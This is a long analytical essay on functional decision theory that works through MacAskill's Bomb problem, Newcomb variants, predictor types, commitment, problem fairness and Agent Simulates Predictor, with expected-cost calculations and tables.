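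A benevolent predictor, who predicts Left whenever that would come true, plants a bomb for the hybrid agent only by accident. If this happens with probability 10⁻²⁴, the hybrid has an expected cost of $10⁻²², compared with $10⁻¹⁸ for always Left. With a malevolent predictor, who predicts Right whenever that would come true, the hybrid's expected cost is almost $100. It is $50 if the predictor flips a fair coin when either prediction would come true. FDT makes the same comparison, selecting the hybrid if q is below the threshold and always Left if it is above. FDT therefore selects always Left unless the agent is extraordinarily sure of the predictor's goodwill.

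The predictor's goodwill matters less when the predictor is less accurate. If ε is one in a million, always taking Left costs $1 on average, and the hybrid is better when q is below 1%. If ε is above 1 in 10,000, the hybrid is better even against a predictor who always prefers to plant the bomb, because always taking Left costs more than $100 on average.

Heighn objected that a malevolent predictor could easily make the hybrid agent pay. Achmiz replied that such a predictor could just as easily "mistakenly" predict Right for someone committed to Left, and burn her to death. But the predictor can charge the hybrid agent $100 in every game without ever making a false forecast, whereas every bomb he plants for an agent who always takes Left is a false forecast. The stipulated error rate limits how often he can plant those bombs. Achmiz's reply works only if that rate doesn't apply to agents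 who always take Left. That reading is possible, but it drops MacAskill's assumption that the predictor is reliable about the agent in front of him.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a reason why a predictor might want the harmful forecast to come true. In its example, an extortionist encrypts a company's data and charges $100 to restore it. Like the blackmailer with the secret, he attacks only if he expects to be paid, because a refusal would mean wasted effort and attention from the police. If a company would pay once attacked, his forecast that it will pay comes true as soon as he attacks, and he profits. If the company has a policy of refusing, he can't make a profitable forecast that would come true. MacAskill's predictor has no such motive, so the example doesn't show that q is high in the original problem, but it does show that a hybrid policy is dangerous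 against anyone who gains from triggering the exception.

### Seeing a bomb and seeing an error

Achmiz worded his exception as a response to the predictor's mistake. If the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, she can't follow that instruction. Once there is a bomb, the predictor is mistaken only if she takes Left, so an instruction to take Right if the predictor is mistaken, and Left otherwise, would tell her to take Right if and only if she takes Left.

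Her policy can depend on whether there is a bomb, but not on whether the predictor has made an error. If the rule only requires the forecast to come true, she never witnesses a false one, because taking Right makes it correct. She may think in every game that she is escaping a false forecast, and if the predictor is malevolent, she will pay $100 each time for what she believes is a freak accident.

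Schmied illustrates the point, perhaps unintentionally, in a monologue for an agent facing Bomb* who has committed herself to Left and finds a bomb there. She shouts at the dead Omega, asking why he thought she would choose Right. Later she lunges for the box on the right but stops before taking it. If she had taken it, Omega's prediction would have been correct, so she can truly say that he misjudged her choice only if she goes on to take Left.

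The instruction does make sense if the forecast concerns something other than her present choice. If the predictor simulates her finding an empty box, she can know that she would have taken that box, and so infer from the bomb that he was wrong. That forecast is still wrong if she now takes Right. So an agent who wants an exception for errors needs evidence of an error that her own response can't remove.

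Such evidence can reveal a malfunction even when the forecast is true. A benevolent predictor might intend to predict Left for a hybrid agent but plant a bomb because his hand slips. She takes Right, so the forecast implied by the bomb comes true even though his procedure malfunctioned. Distinguishing a malfunction from a false forecast is useful because she may be able to detect a malfunction without first knowing what she will do.

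### A warning lamp missing from the simulation

Suppose a lamp above the real boxes lights up if the machinery has planted a bomb even though the simulated agent took Left. The predictor simulates the agent facing a bomb with the lamp dark. The agent can now have a policy with a narrower exception, taking Right only if there is a bomb and the lamp is lit, and Left otherwise.

Let ε be the probability that a malfunction plants a bomb after the simulated agent has taken Left. An agent with this policy takes Left in the simulation, so she finds a bomb only after a malfunction. If the lamp never fails, she pays $100 in that case and lives, so the expected cost of her policy is εf, or $10⁻²². The expected cost is $10⁻¹⁸ for always taking Left and nearly $100 for the original hybrid policy, which ignores the lamp.

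An imperfect lamp still helps. Suppose malfunctions occur once in 10,000 games and the lamp detects 99% of them. Always taking Left costs $100 on average and the original hybrid costs $99.99. The policy that uses the lamp costs 0.0001 × (0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), or about $1.01, almost all of it from malfunctions the lamp misses. False alarms cost nothing, because Left is then empty and she takes it as usual.

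FDT also supports the exception. The predictor ran the agent's decision procedure only on the observation "bomb with the lamp dark", which is different from "bomb with the lamp lit". The agent can therefore save herself when the lamp is lit without changing the prediction.

All this depends on the simulated agent not seeing a lit lamp. If the lamp is lit both in the simulation and above the real boxes, the simulated agent takes Right, the predictor plants a bomb, and the exception costs about $100 again. The outcome is worse if the lamp is lit only in the simulation. The predictor again plants a bomb, but the real agent sees no warning, takes Left and dies. The exception is worthwhile only if the chance of this mismatch is below about ε, so an agent dealing with MacAskill's predictor would need to be extremely sure what the simulation contains.

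*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an agent who is clever enough to tell without a lamp whether she is in a simulation. In Newcomb's problem, she would take one box if simulated and both if real, getting the most money possible. In the Bomb problem, the corresponding policy is to take Left in the simulation and Right if she is real and sees a bomb. If the simulation fails with probability ε, this policy also costs εf, and FDT would select it.

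Whether MacAskill's problem allows such an agent depends on what the error rate covers. If it covers only what people actually do, the problem allows her, since she nearly always finds Left empty and takes it, as the predictor forecast. But in Bomb*, the error rate covers what she would do on seeing a real bomb. The predictor would be wrong about that every time, so an agent who can exploit the simulation in this way is inconsistent with the problem as stated.

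### A record against other agents

The error rate ε might also be only the proportion of the predictor's past forecasts that were false, which doesn't directly measure the chance of an error about the next agent. A participant in the discussion under Heighn's post used two imaginary agents to explain why even a nearly perfect record might be worthless. One always does whatever the predictor has forecast, even if that means burning to death, and the other always does the opposite, as Bob does. A random-number generator would score 100% on agents of the first kind, while every predictor would score zero on agents of the second.

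Since the boxes are open, a confirming agent takes Right if she sees a bomb and Left if she doesn't. This is the hybrid policy, which CDT and EDT agents and most other people would follow without caring whether they confirmed the prediction. A trillion trillion games with ordinary people could therefore produce MacAskill's record even if the predictor had tossed a coin each time, and the single failure might be someone who took the wrong box by accident.

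If the predictor does toss a coin, always taking Left costs $500,000 on average and the hybrid costs $50, half the cost of always taking Right. FDT selects the hybrid because the coin doesn't depend on the agent's procedure. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the predictor probably simulates her response to a bomb with an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, as his record suggests, but may be a coin-tosser whose record comes from confirming agents. She should adopt the hybrid if she thinks the probability of the coin is more than about 1 in 5,000. If the record consists of games against confirming agents, it can't lower that probability, because a highly accurate predictor and a coin would both have produced it.

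More useful evidence would come from agents who don't adjust their choice to the forecast. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends testing a claimed predictor with randomised trials, to make sure he is following people's decisions and not some superficial correlation. In the Bomb problem, with a small fine in place of the bomb, a tester could choose at random which players to bind to Left and which to Right, and see whether the predictor gets them right. Someone guessing by coin flip would get all 20 out of 20 right only about once in a million attempts, so 20 such games would be better evidence of his skill than a trillion trillion games against people who avoid bombs. He might still be able to recognise a binding but not predict a free choice.

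But twenty games wouldn't justify taking Left. When the predictor simulates the bomb, always taking Left is better than the hybrid only if his error rate for such agents is below 1 in 10,001. If his error rate were 1 in 10,000, just above that threshold, he would still have about a 5% chance of making 30,000 correct forecasts in a row. So the agent would need tens of thousands of successful trials, or a good understanding of how he works, before she had much reason to trust him with her life.

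The participant who described the confirming and defying agents also concluded that an agent should commit to defying the forecast whenever she finds herself in a situation she would rather avoid, because an accurate predictor can't play openly against someone who defies him. Combined with taking Left when it is empty, this means always taking Left, a policy Soares defended for much the same reason.

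The advice is sound if the predictor avoids false forecasts about agents like her, but fatal if he doesn't care whether they are false. She can't learn which is the case from his record with confirming agents, because he could not have been wrong about any of them.

### The note and the possibility of being simulated

The predictor's note raises a timing problem. According to a footnote in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the predictor has to write the note before running the simulation if the simulated agent is to read it. But he decides whether to plant the bomb only after seeing the result, so the note can't carry information about the bomb. In the footnote's solution, he simulates her reading a note that announces a bomb. If she would take Right, he leaves both the note and the bomb, and if she would take Left, he leaves neither. This makes the note informative and gives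 the same costs as simulating her in front of a bomb.

A predictor who tries out forecasts until one would come true can also leave an informative note, because he can test each possible note along with its forecast. The note then tells a hybrid agent truthfully that he predicted Right, but it doesn't tell her that he could equally truthfully have predicted Left. In either case the open box already shows her whether there is a bomb, so the note adds only an explanation of how it got there. (The post's one-sentence summary of the problem puts the bomb in Left after a forecast of Left. This must be a slip, since its extortion example follows MacAskill's rule. With the rule reversed, anyone who takes an empty Left and avoids a bomb would falsify every forecast.)

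Armstrong's thought that the agent is probably a simulation also depends on the stipulation. If the predictor simulates her only with an empty box, an agent who sees a bomb knows that she is real. If he simulates her only with the lamp dark, an agent who sees it lit also knows that she is real. If he tries out forecasts, she may be in one of his trials, but a predictor who tests "Left" first and stops once a forecast proves correct never simulates a bomb for the hybrid agent. If he tosses a coin instead, he doesn't simulate her at all.

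The table uses V = $1,000,000 and f = $100. Except in the last row, an agent who always takes Left has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of finding a bomb.

| Stipulation | Cost of always Left | Cost of the hybrid policy | Best policy | FDT's choice on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor forecasts her response to a bomb, as in Bomb* | $10⁻¹⁸ | just under $100 | Always Left | Left |
| He simulates her finding Left empty | $10⁻¹⁸ | $10⁻²² | Hybrid | Right |
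| He needs a forecast that comes true, and prefers "Left" | $10⁻¹⁸ | $10⁻²² | Hybrid | Right |
| He needs a forecast that comes true, and prefers "Right" | $10⁻¹⁸ | just under $100 | Always Left | Left |
| He simulates a bomb with the lamp dark, and the real lamp reveals every malfunction | $10⁻¹⁸ | just under $100 | Right if there is a bomb and the lamp is lit, otherwise Left ($10⁻²²) | Right if the lamp is lit, otherwise Left |
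| His record comes from confirming agents, and he tosses a coin | $500,000 | $50 | Hybrid | Right |

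## Predictors that do not model the agent's reasoning

The argument that no commitment beats FDT assumes that an agent's results depend only on her policy. That assumption is plausible when the predictor works out what she would do. But a predictor can also base its prediction on where she was born, what she has signed or which decision theory she follows.

### Scots and English

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to two-box. A predictor who knows this can fill the opaque box for Scots and leave it empty for the English without knowing anything else about them. The predictor might instead rely on how the agent has acted in the past, or paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind.

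Suppose that 90% of Scots one-box and 90% of the English two-box, so a predictor that goes only by nationality is right 90% of the time. A Scot gets $1,000,000 if she one-boxes and $1,001,000 if she two-boxes. An English agent gets nothing if she one-boxes and $1,000 if she two-boxes. An agent's decision procedure has no effect on where she was born, so the forecast does not subjunctively depend on her choice, and FDT recommends two-boxing. An EDT agent who knows her nationality also two-boxes, because her choice is no further evidence about what is in the box. If she didn't know her nationality, one-boxing would be evidence that she was Scottish. With equal numbers of Scots and English among the players, she would value one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000.

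Committing to one-box would cost anyone $1,000, no matter when she did it, because the prediction depends on whether she is Scottish, and the commitment can't change that. FDT already selects the best policy here, which is to two-box.

In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn accepts that FDT two-boxes against this predictor. MacAskill had anticipated that answer and thinks it removes much of the motivation for FDT, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used another method. He adds that most ways of predicting people don't involve running or representing their algorithm, so FDT would two-box in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. Heighn replies that he doesn't care what originally motivated FDT, only whether it gives the right answer in each version of the problem.

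The test that separated Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion also provides a fuller answer to MacAskill. A CDT agent would pay nothing to be bound to one-box before a predictor looks up her birthplace. In the original problem, anyone can become one of the rich one-boxers by being predictably willing to one-box, but an English agent can't become a Scot that way. MacAskill is right that someone who favours one-boxing purely because of the correlation may well find that FDT isn't the theory she wanted.

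### Why the Scots one-box

Abram Demski, commenting on a draft of MacAskill's post, points out that national habits have causes, some of which may also affect how the agent reasons. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this explains their choices. If the agent is one of them, imagining that she chose differently may mean imagining that all the others did too. Demski thinks 10% might be too few to change the forecast.

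That depends on how the predictor uses his figures. If he surveys Scots and fills the box with a probability equal to the share who one-box, the readers of the tale can together raise that probability by 10 percentage points. This raises the agent's expected payoff by $100,000, and one-boxing costs her $1,000, so FDT recommends one-boxing. If he fills the box for every Scot whenever most of them one-box, the readers matter only when the other Scots are close to evenly split. One Scot's commitment would achieve much less than FDT does here, because it wouldn't change how the other readers choose.

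*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* considers Scots who one-box because they follow something like FDT. If the predictor rewards them for following that theory, whatever it recommends, they should take both boxes and get $1,001,000, and according to the post they will eventually realise this. But they can keep getting the extra $1,000 only while the predictor relies on old survey figures. If he surveys them again after they switch, he will expect Scots to two-box and leave their boxes empty. FDT agents who foresee that the survey will reflect their shared decision procedure therefore have a reason to keep one-boxing.

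### Where modelling begins

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes abruptly between similar cases. Suppose a physical condition, like the arterial lesion, inclines people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that a person examines the condition and puts the money in the box if the condition will lead the agent to one-box. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend one-boxing in this case, and he finds it arbitrary that adding a person should change the advice. Heighn replies that FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, because the person's forecast depends on the condition and not on the agent's decision procedure.

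In MacAskill's second version, the condition becomes gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor who models the agent. Heighn again denies that there is a sharp jump, but FDT's advice has to change at some point. A better reply, from commenters on MacAskill's post, is that a small change in circumstances often changes which decision is best. For example, a traveller who always picks the cheaper of two hotels will switch as soon as its price rises above the other's.

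The same thing happens when the agent is unsure how the predictor works. Let m be her probability that he models her, in which case he has a 1% chance of being wrong about her choice. Otherwise he predicts from her nationality. One-boxing is worth $980,000m − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so FDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when m rises above 1 in 980. Near that point the two choices are worth almost the same, so a tiny change in m can change her choice but hardly affects her expected winnings.

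The low threshold also weakens MacAskill's claim about the vast majority of Newcomb problems. A human predictor who mostly goes by nationality may also form some impression of how the agent thinks. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a shrewd person who predicts by gut feeling, and concludes that the agent should usually take both boxes. This seems wrong with the usual sums, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if being a one-boxer raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. Even a moderately perceptive person should predict well enough to make that much difference.

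### The foreign calculator

A deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether a predictor models the agent's procedure. MacAskill imagines a calculator from a foreign land that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, but if it means "positive", the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how people interpret the symbols. He concludes that FDT recommends one-boxing under one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two-boxing under another.

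Heighn replies that the calculators run different algorithms but share a part that computes the sum, so both depend on the same function however people read the display. Stuart Armstrong's reply, in a comment on MacAskill's post, is that they are isomorphic, which means that one can translate each into the other by relabelling. If the agent says "two-box" and her simulation says "deux boîtes", she can still see that the two answers go together. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* builds a version of FDT on this idea. Let f be the function the agent computes, g a process elsewhere and φ a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs. The two are isomorphic if

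g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the inputs x that matter. For the calculators, φ leaves the sums alone and adds or removes the minus sign in the answers.

These replies deal with the minus sign, but MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. If any relabelling is allowed, many physical processes each run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might match the agent's decision procedure, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice of boxes. Demski agrees that a successful theory must not have this consequence and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory.

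The pragmatic version of FDT avoids the problem by starting from what CDT recommends. The agent looks for isomorphisms between her own procedure and parts of the world, using ordinary methods such as comparing code or testing many inputs. She weights each by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if she expects to gain by it. Nobody has found an isomorphism with the US economy that she could use. This approach is workable, but two agents facing the same predictor may choose differently because one is better at finding isomorphisms, which the post accepts. An agent who overlooks a real isomorphism can therefore do worse than someone who committed to the best policy beforehand.

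Demski also argues that CDT has a similar gap, since it takes a causal graph as given. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers. This is a fair point about agents who can experiment, but many Newcomb problems happen only once.

The value of committing can be clear even when it is unclear what FDT recommends to an agent who hasn't committed. An agent who can commit before the prediction may only need to know whether doing so makes the predictor more likely to fill the box, which randomised trials can test.

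### A register of contracts

In an invented example, the predictor checks a public register of contracts in which people have promised to one-box, and he fills the opaque box for everyone who has signed. He doesn't study the agents themselves. A signatory who takes both boxes pays a $5,000 fine, so signatories take one box and get $1,000,000.

This predictor responds only to signatures, so an FDT agent who never signed finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000, even though she would have been willing to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents don't need binding commitments because they can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly", but adopting a predisposition without signing doesn't change this predictor's prediction.

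The comparison is uneven, though, because the signatory had an option that the FDT agent lacked. If the FDT agent hears about the game while the register is still open, she can sign too, and a policy must also specify whether she does.

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $1,000,000 |
| Sign, then take both boxes | $996,000 |
| Don't sign, then take both boxes | $1,000 |
| Don't sign, then take one box | $0 |

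FDT selects the first policy. So do CDT and EDT, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. An agent that commits gets $999,000 more than an FDT agent that can't commit, but no more than an FDT agent with the same options.

Without the fine, an FDT agent who cared only about money would sign, then take both boxes and get $1,001,000. FDT recommends keeping a promise when someone has forecast whether the agent will keep it, but this predictor has only checked for a signature. An agent who had physically bound herself to one-box would get $1,000 less.

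An agent may also hear about the register without knowing whether she will ever meet the predictor. If signing costs $100, it is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of meeting him is above about 1 in 10,000. Below that, an agent who follows FDT does not sign, and she misses out on $999,000 if she does meet him. Someone who signed on a whim does better in that case, just as someone who bought overpriced insurance does better if her house burns down.

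### Newcomb's Revenge

In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, the agent faces the same two boxes as in the ordinary Newcomb's Problem, but the predictor forecasts what she would do in that problem. It fills the opaque box if she would two-box in the ordinary problem and leaves it empty if she would one-box. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. The table assumes that the predictor is almost never wrong in either game.

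| What the agent would do in the ordinary problem | Result in the ordinary problem | Result in the Revenge | Average if the games are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

Let r be the probability that the agent faces the ordinary problem, and 1 − r the probability that she faces the Revenge. Being disposed to one-box is worth $1,000,000r + $1,000(1 − r), and being disposed to two-box is worth $1,000r + $1,001,000(1 − r). The two are equal when r is about 0.50025. If the predictor has a 1% chance of being wrong about her choice in the ordinary problem, the threshold is still about 0.50026.

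Schwarz concludes that without more information about the world, nobody can say which disposition is better. One of his readers objects that situations like the ordinary problem are common, because people offer trust to those they expect to honour it, while vengeful demons are rare. If r is 0.99, being disposed to one-box is worth $990,010 and being disposed to two-box is worth $11,000. Schwarz doubts that ordinary life resembles these problems so closely, since people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another. The reader is probably right that rewards for being untrustworthy are rarer than rewards for being trustworthy. But the claim that FDT does best in general can't depend on which situations happen to be common.

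Schwarz also says that FDT agents one-box and therefore do worse in the Revenge. This depends on which probabilities they use. Suppose an agent using the policy form evaluates her options with the probabilities she had before learning which game she was in. She then includes her winnings in the Revenge when she decides what to do in the ordinary problem. If r is below the threshold, she two-boxes in both games, and no commitment could do better. But if she assumes she is in the ordinary problem, she one-boxes, and would have done better on average by committing to two-box before she knew which game it was.

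The demon's forecast also depends on what the simulated agent believes. Suppose the agent is certain to face only the Revenge. If the demon simulates her with that belief, she can use FDT to select a policy of two-boxing in the ordinary problem. She loses nothing by this because she will never face that problem, and she gets $1,001,000. But if the simulated agent believes that only the ordinary problem exists, the simulated agent one-boxes and the real agent finds the box empty. The real agent's policy can't change that result because it starts from different beliefs. Someone bound in advance to two-box in every such game would get $1,000,000 more, if the demon's simulation included the binding. An FDT agent who heard about the demon in time would bind herself too.

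### Punishing a theory by name

Other predictors respond to the agent's decision theory itself. MacAskill imagines a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagines a law under which the government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is right. The commenter's milder, real-world example is that academic philosophers will think an FDT adherent is silly, which will make her sad. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can do best everywhere, because someone can always single it out for punishment.

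A commitment can then beat FDT even if it leads to the same acts. Suppose an inspector fines everyone who decides by FDT $500 before they play Newcomb's problem. The predictor has a 1% chance of being wrong about their choice. An FDT agent one-boxes and expects $989,500. Another agent has had a device installed that makes her one-box, so she no longer decides by FDT or any other theory. She avoids the fine and expects $990,000. An FDT agent who could install the device before the inspection would pay up to $500 for it. She would be following FDT in giving it up, much as a CDT agent follows CDT when she creates Son of CDT.

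A predictor's rule can punish agents who follow a decision theory without naming the theory. For example, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* admits that its version of FDT fails against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing her second-best option.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems, where only the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand matters. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, words the condition differently, requiring that payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithm. A problem is therefore unfair if it pays only agents who chose an option because of its place in the alphabet.

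The inspector is unfair by either definition, but the definitions seem to differ on whether Newcomb's Revenge is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the case of a mind reader who pays agents for being two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, because it punishes behaviour in a different problem. Yet this mind reader, like Schwarz's demon, pays according to the agent's policy regardless of her reasons, which *Fair problem class* seems to allow. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between the ordinary problem and the Revenge, since each favours one disposition. If a coin toss decides which of the two games the agent plays, they become parts of a single dilemma, and the agent's payoff depends only on what she would do in it. It is hard to see why adding the coin should make the demon fair.

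MacAskill calls the claim that FDT does best in a certain class of problems a weak argument, because nobody can define the class or show that it is interesting. He adds that even with a definition, the claim would beg the question, because CDT and EDT agents each think that their own choices have the highest expected utility. Heighn agrees that fairness needs an exact definition, though he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have done a good job of defining it so far.

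In his referee report, Schwarz asks what it means for the outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist could say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* mentions people who have a related complaint, that the predictor makes its forecast by analysing the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to acts. This answers the complaint about the algorithm, but it won't satisfy a causal decision theorist, who denies that the decision controls the contents of the box.

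Schwarz also gives an example with no predictor. A woman knows that having a child would make her life miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. If following FDT meant staying childless, she probably wouldn't exist, so under FDT she should have the child. A CDT agent in her place stays childless and has a better life.

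The outcome depends on what the father did, but a supporter of FDT can't easily call the case unfair for that reason. The outcome of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy also depends on what the copy does, and Yudkowsky and Soares count that case as a success for FDT. The supporter can reply that a CDT agent whose father also followed CDT would probably never have been born. A binding commitment to stay childless would improve the woman's life, provided her father couldn't have made the same commitment.

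Demski makes the setting for the claim more exact by representing a problem as a one-player game, drawn as a tree of chance events and choices with a payoff at the end of each path. If the player can't distinguish two points in the tree, she has to make the same choice at both. The simulated choice and the real choice in Newcomb's problem are two such points, and so are the demon's simulation and the real ordinary problem in the Revenge. The register fits if the tree starts before anyone signs, but the inspector doesn't, because nothing in the tree represents the theory by which the player chooses. Demski says that this kind of tree can't represent an unfair problem. Each policy has a definite average payoff over the whole tree, and he interprets the claim that FDT does best to mean that it selects the policy with the highest average.

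This answers MacAskill's complaint that the class has no definition, but not the charge of begging the question. A causal decision theorist wants each choice to be best from the point the player has reached, regardless of the average over the whole tree. The foreign calculator problem arises here too, because someone has to decide whether the simulated choice and the real one are the same choice. Demski acknowledges that the trees leave out games with several players and agents who are uncertain about mathematical facts.

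## Commitments made before the agent has finished reasoning

Demski's trees don't cover agents who are uncertain about mathematical facts, as every real agent is. An agent may have a predictor's whole program in front of her and still not know what it will output, because she hasn't worked it out. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that already follow from what the agent knows. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it, because it gives every provable claim a probability of 1. The argument that no commitment beats FDT also leaves it out, since it depends on the assumption that working out the best policy costs nothing and doesn't affect the prediction. If the work only costs money, the agent can weigh that cost like any other, but her problem is harder if the work changes what the predictor does.

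### An agent who calculates the forecast

Gary Drescher proposed the best-known case, "Agent Simulates Predictor", in April 2010. Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*. Drescher commented there that he had distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

The game is Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The predictor is a program with modest computing power that is good at reasoning about other programs. The agent has far more computing power, enough to run the predictor's whole program and see its prediction.

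She does this first and then treats the forecast as settled, so she takes both boxes whatever it is. If it is "one-box", the million is there and taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000. If it is "two-box", the opaque box is empty and she still gets $1,000.

The predictor doesn't have enough time to run her program, but it can see from her code that she will find out the forecast and then take both boxes, whatever the forecast is. So it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. Her simulation of the predictor outputs "two-box", and she leaves with $1,000. A one-line program that takes only the opaque box, without calculating anything, gets $1,000,000 because the predictor can read the line and fill the box.

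One commenter thought the problem contradictory because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent assumes the forecast would be the same whatever she chose. But the forecast is correct, because she does take both boxes. Only her assumption is questionable, and the problem is about what happens to agents who make it. Another commenter called the problem ill-posed because a predictor should respond only to an agent's strategy, not to the theory that produced it. This predictor does respond only to what she will do, which it learns by reading her code. It would fill the box for any program it could foresee taking one box.

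### The same search with two results

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal model in which the same kind of agent gets the million in one case and loses it in another. The model uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual set for all of mathematics. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

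The agent looks first for a proof that one of her acts leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. She performs the first act for which she finds a proof. The predictor searches for a proof of what she will do. It fills the box if it proves that she will one-box, and leaves it empty if it proves that she will two-box or finds no proof.

In the first case, the agent uses ZFC but can only check proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic for as long as it needs. She can prove that her one-boxing is equivalent to the predictor finding a proof that she one-boxes. It follows that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, she can't prove that any action leads to $1,001,000, so she takes one box. The predictor can trace her finite search step by step, so it proves that she one-boxes, and it fills the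 box.

In the second case the setup is reversed, so the predictor uses ZFC with a limit on proof length and the agent searches Peano arithmetic for as long as she needs. She can trace the predictor's search, so she can prove what the forecast is. She takes both boxes either way, because she can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000 if the forecast is "one-box", and the best she can prove if it is "two-box" is that two-boxing leads to $1,000. The predictor can quickly prove that she will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

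She therefore gets the million when she can prove how the forecast depends on her choice but can't calculate the forecast itself, and loses it when the reverse is true. A commenter on the post suggested that two-boxing might be right in the reverse case, since the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to nothing and can't prove that it leads to $1,000,000.

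### Whether this refutes FDT

Running the predictor's program is much like making the opaque box transparent. An FDT agent who sees a full box doesn't condition on seeing it. If she treats a calculated forecast the same way, she supposes that a different output of her procedure would have come with a different forecast, so she takes one box. The predictor can foresee this too, and she gets $1,000,000, as the one-line program does. If she instead adds the calculated forecast to P, her starting probabilities, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The published formula allows either, because P is an input to it.

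Drescher's problem therefore refutes only the second way of computing FDT, but nobody has a general method for computing it the first way. Whoever draws the graph G can include an arrow from the agent's procedure to the forecast. An agent who has to discover that arrow herself must work out what the predictor would have output if she had chosen differently, which is harder now that she has already calculated what it does output.

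Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never assign a negative value to information. This can't be true of an agent who adds everything she calculates to P. She would pay up to $999,000 to be prevented from running the predictor's program, provided the predictor knew she couldn't run it. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold for a similar reason.

A reader of Slepnev's post asked whether the agent could prove that any proof beyond a certain length would earn her only $1,000. The answer was that she could, but finding the long proof would harm her only if she acted on it. She needs a rule for ignoring some of what she works out, and Slepnev's formal version of decision theory didn't have one.

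### Choosing a policy early

Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2017) offers such a rule in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent chooses a policy after only a little reasoning, and the policy specifies how to use whatever she works out later. She gets her probabilities from a logical inductor, an algorithm that estimates the probabilities of mathematical claims, improving the longer it runs. It works like a market in which programs bet on claims, and the price of each claim serves as its probability.

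Suppose the agent chooses her policy after a minute, the predictor has an hour to make its forecast, and the agent has a year before she must act. After a minute, she can't yet have calculated the forecast, but she can know that the predictor has time to repeat her reasoning and learn her policy. The box will therefore be full if she commits to one-boxing, so she does. She may spend the rest of the year simulating the predictor, but her policy doesn't depend on the result, and she gets $1,000,000. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks she is at least 95% likely to one-box, she can choose a policy of one-boxing with probability just above 95%, as in the ordinary problem.

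The method also works for counterfactual mugging when the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose the predictor asks for the $100 if a certain distant digit of pi is odd and, if the digit is even, rewards agents who would have paid. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd, she knows it could never have been even. But if the calculation takes more than a minute, then after one minute of reasoning she still gives odd and even a probability of one half each. A policy of paying is then worth as much to her as it is before a coin toss, so she adopts it.

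### How early is early enough

Demski calls his proposal "just a dirty trick" because the result depends on when the agent chooses, and he has no principle for picking that moment. She may choose too late, when she already knows the forecast, or too early, when her beliefs are still foolish. After ten seconds, for example, she may not have worked out whether the predictor rewards one-boxing or, like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, punishes people who are disposed to do it.

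Even if an agent could find a suitable moment to commit when facing one predictor, after she understands the problem but before she has calculated the prediction, there may be no moment that suits two predictors. Suppose she could calculate the first predictor's forecast within a minute but would need an hour to understand the rules that the second one follows. Any single moment is then too late for the first or too early for the second. She could commit quickly about the first and postpone the second, but only if she could already tell which was which. One commenter proposed that the agent look for such problems at the very beginning and decide about each as soon as she detects it. Demski answered that her beliefs at that point wouldn't be good enough to detect them.

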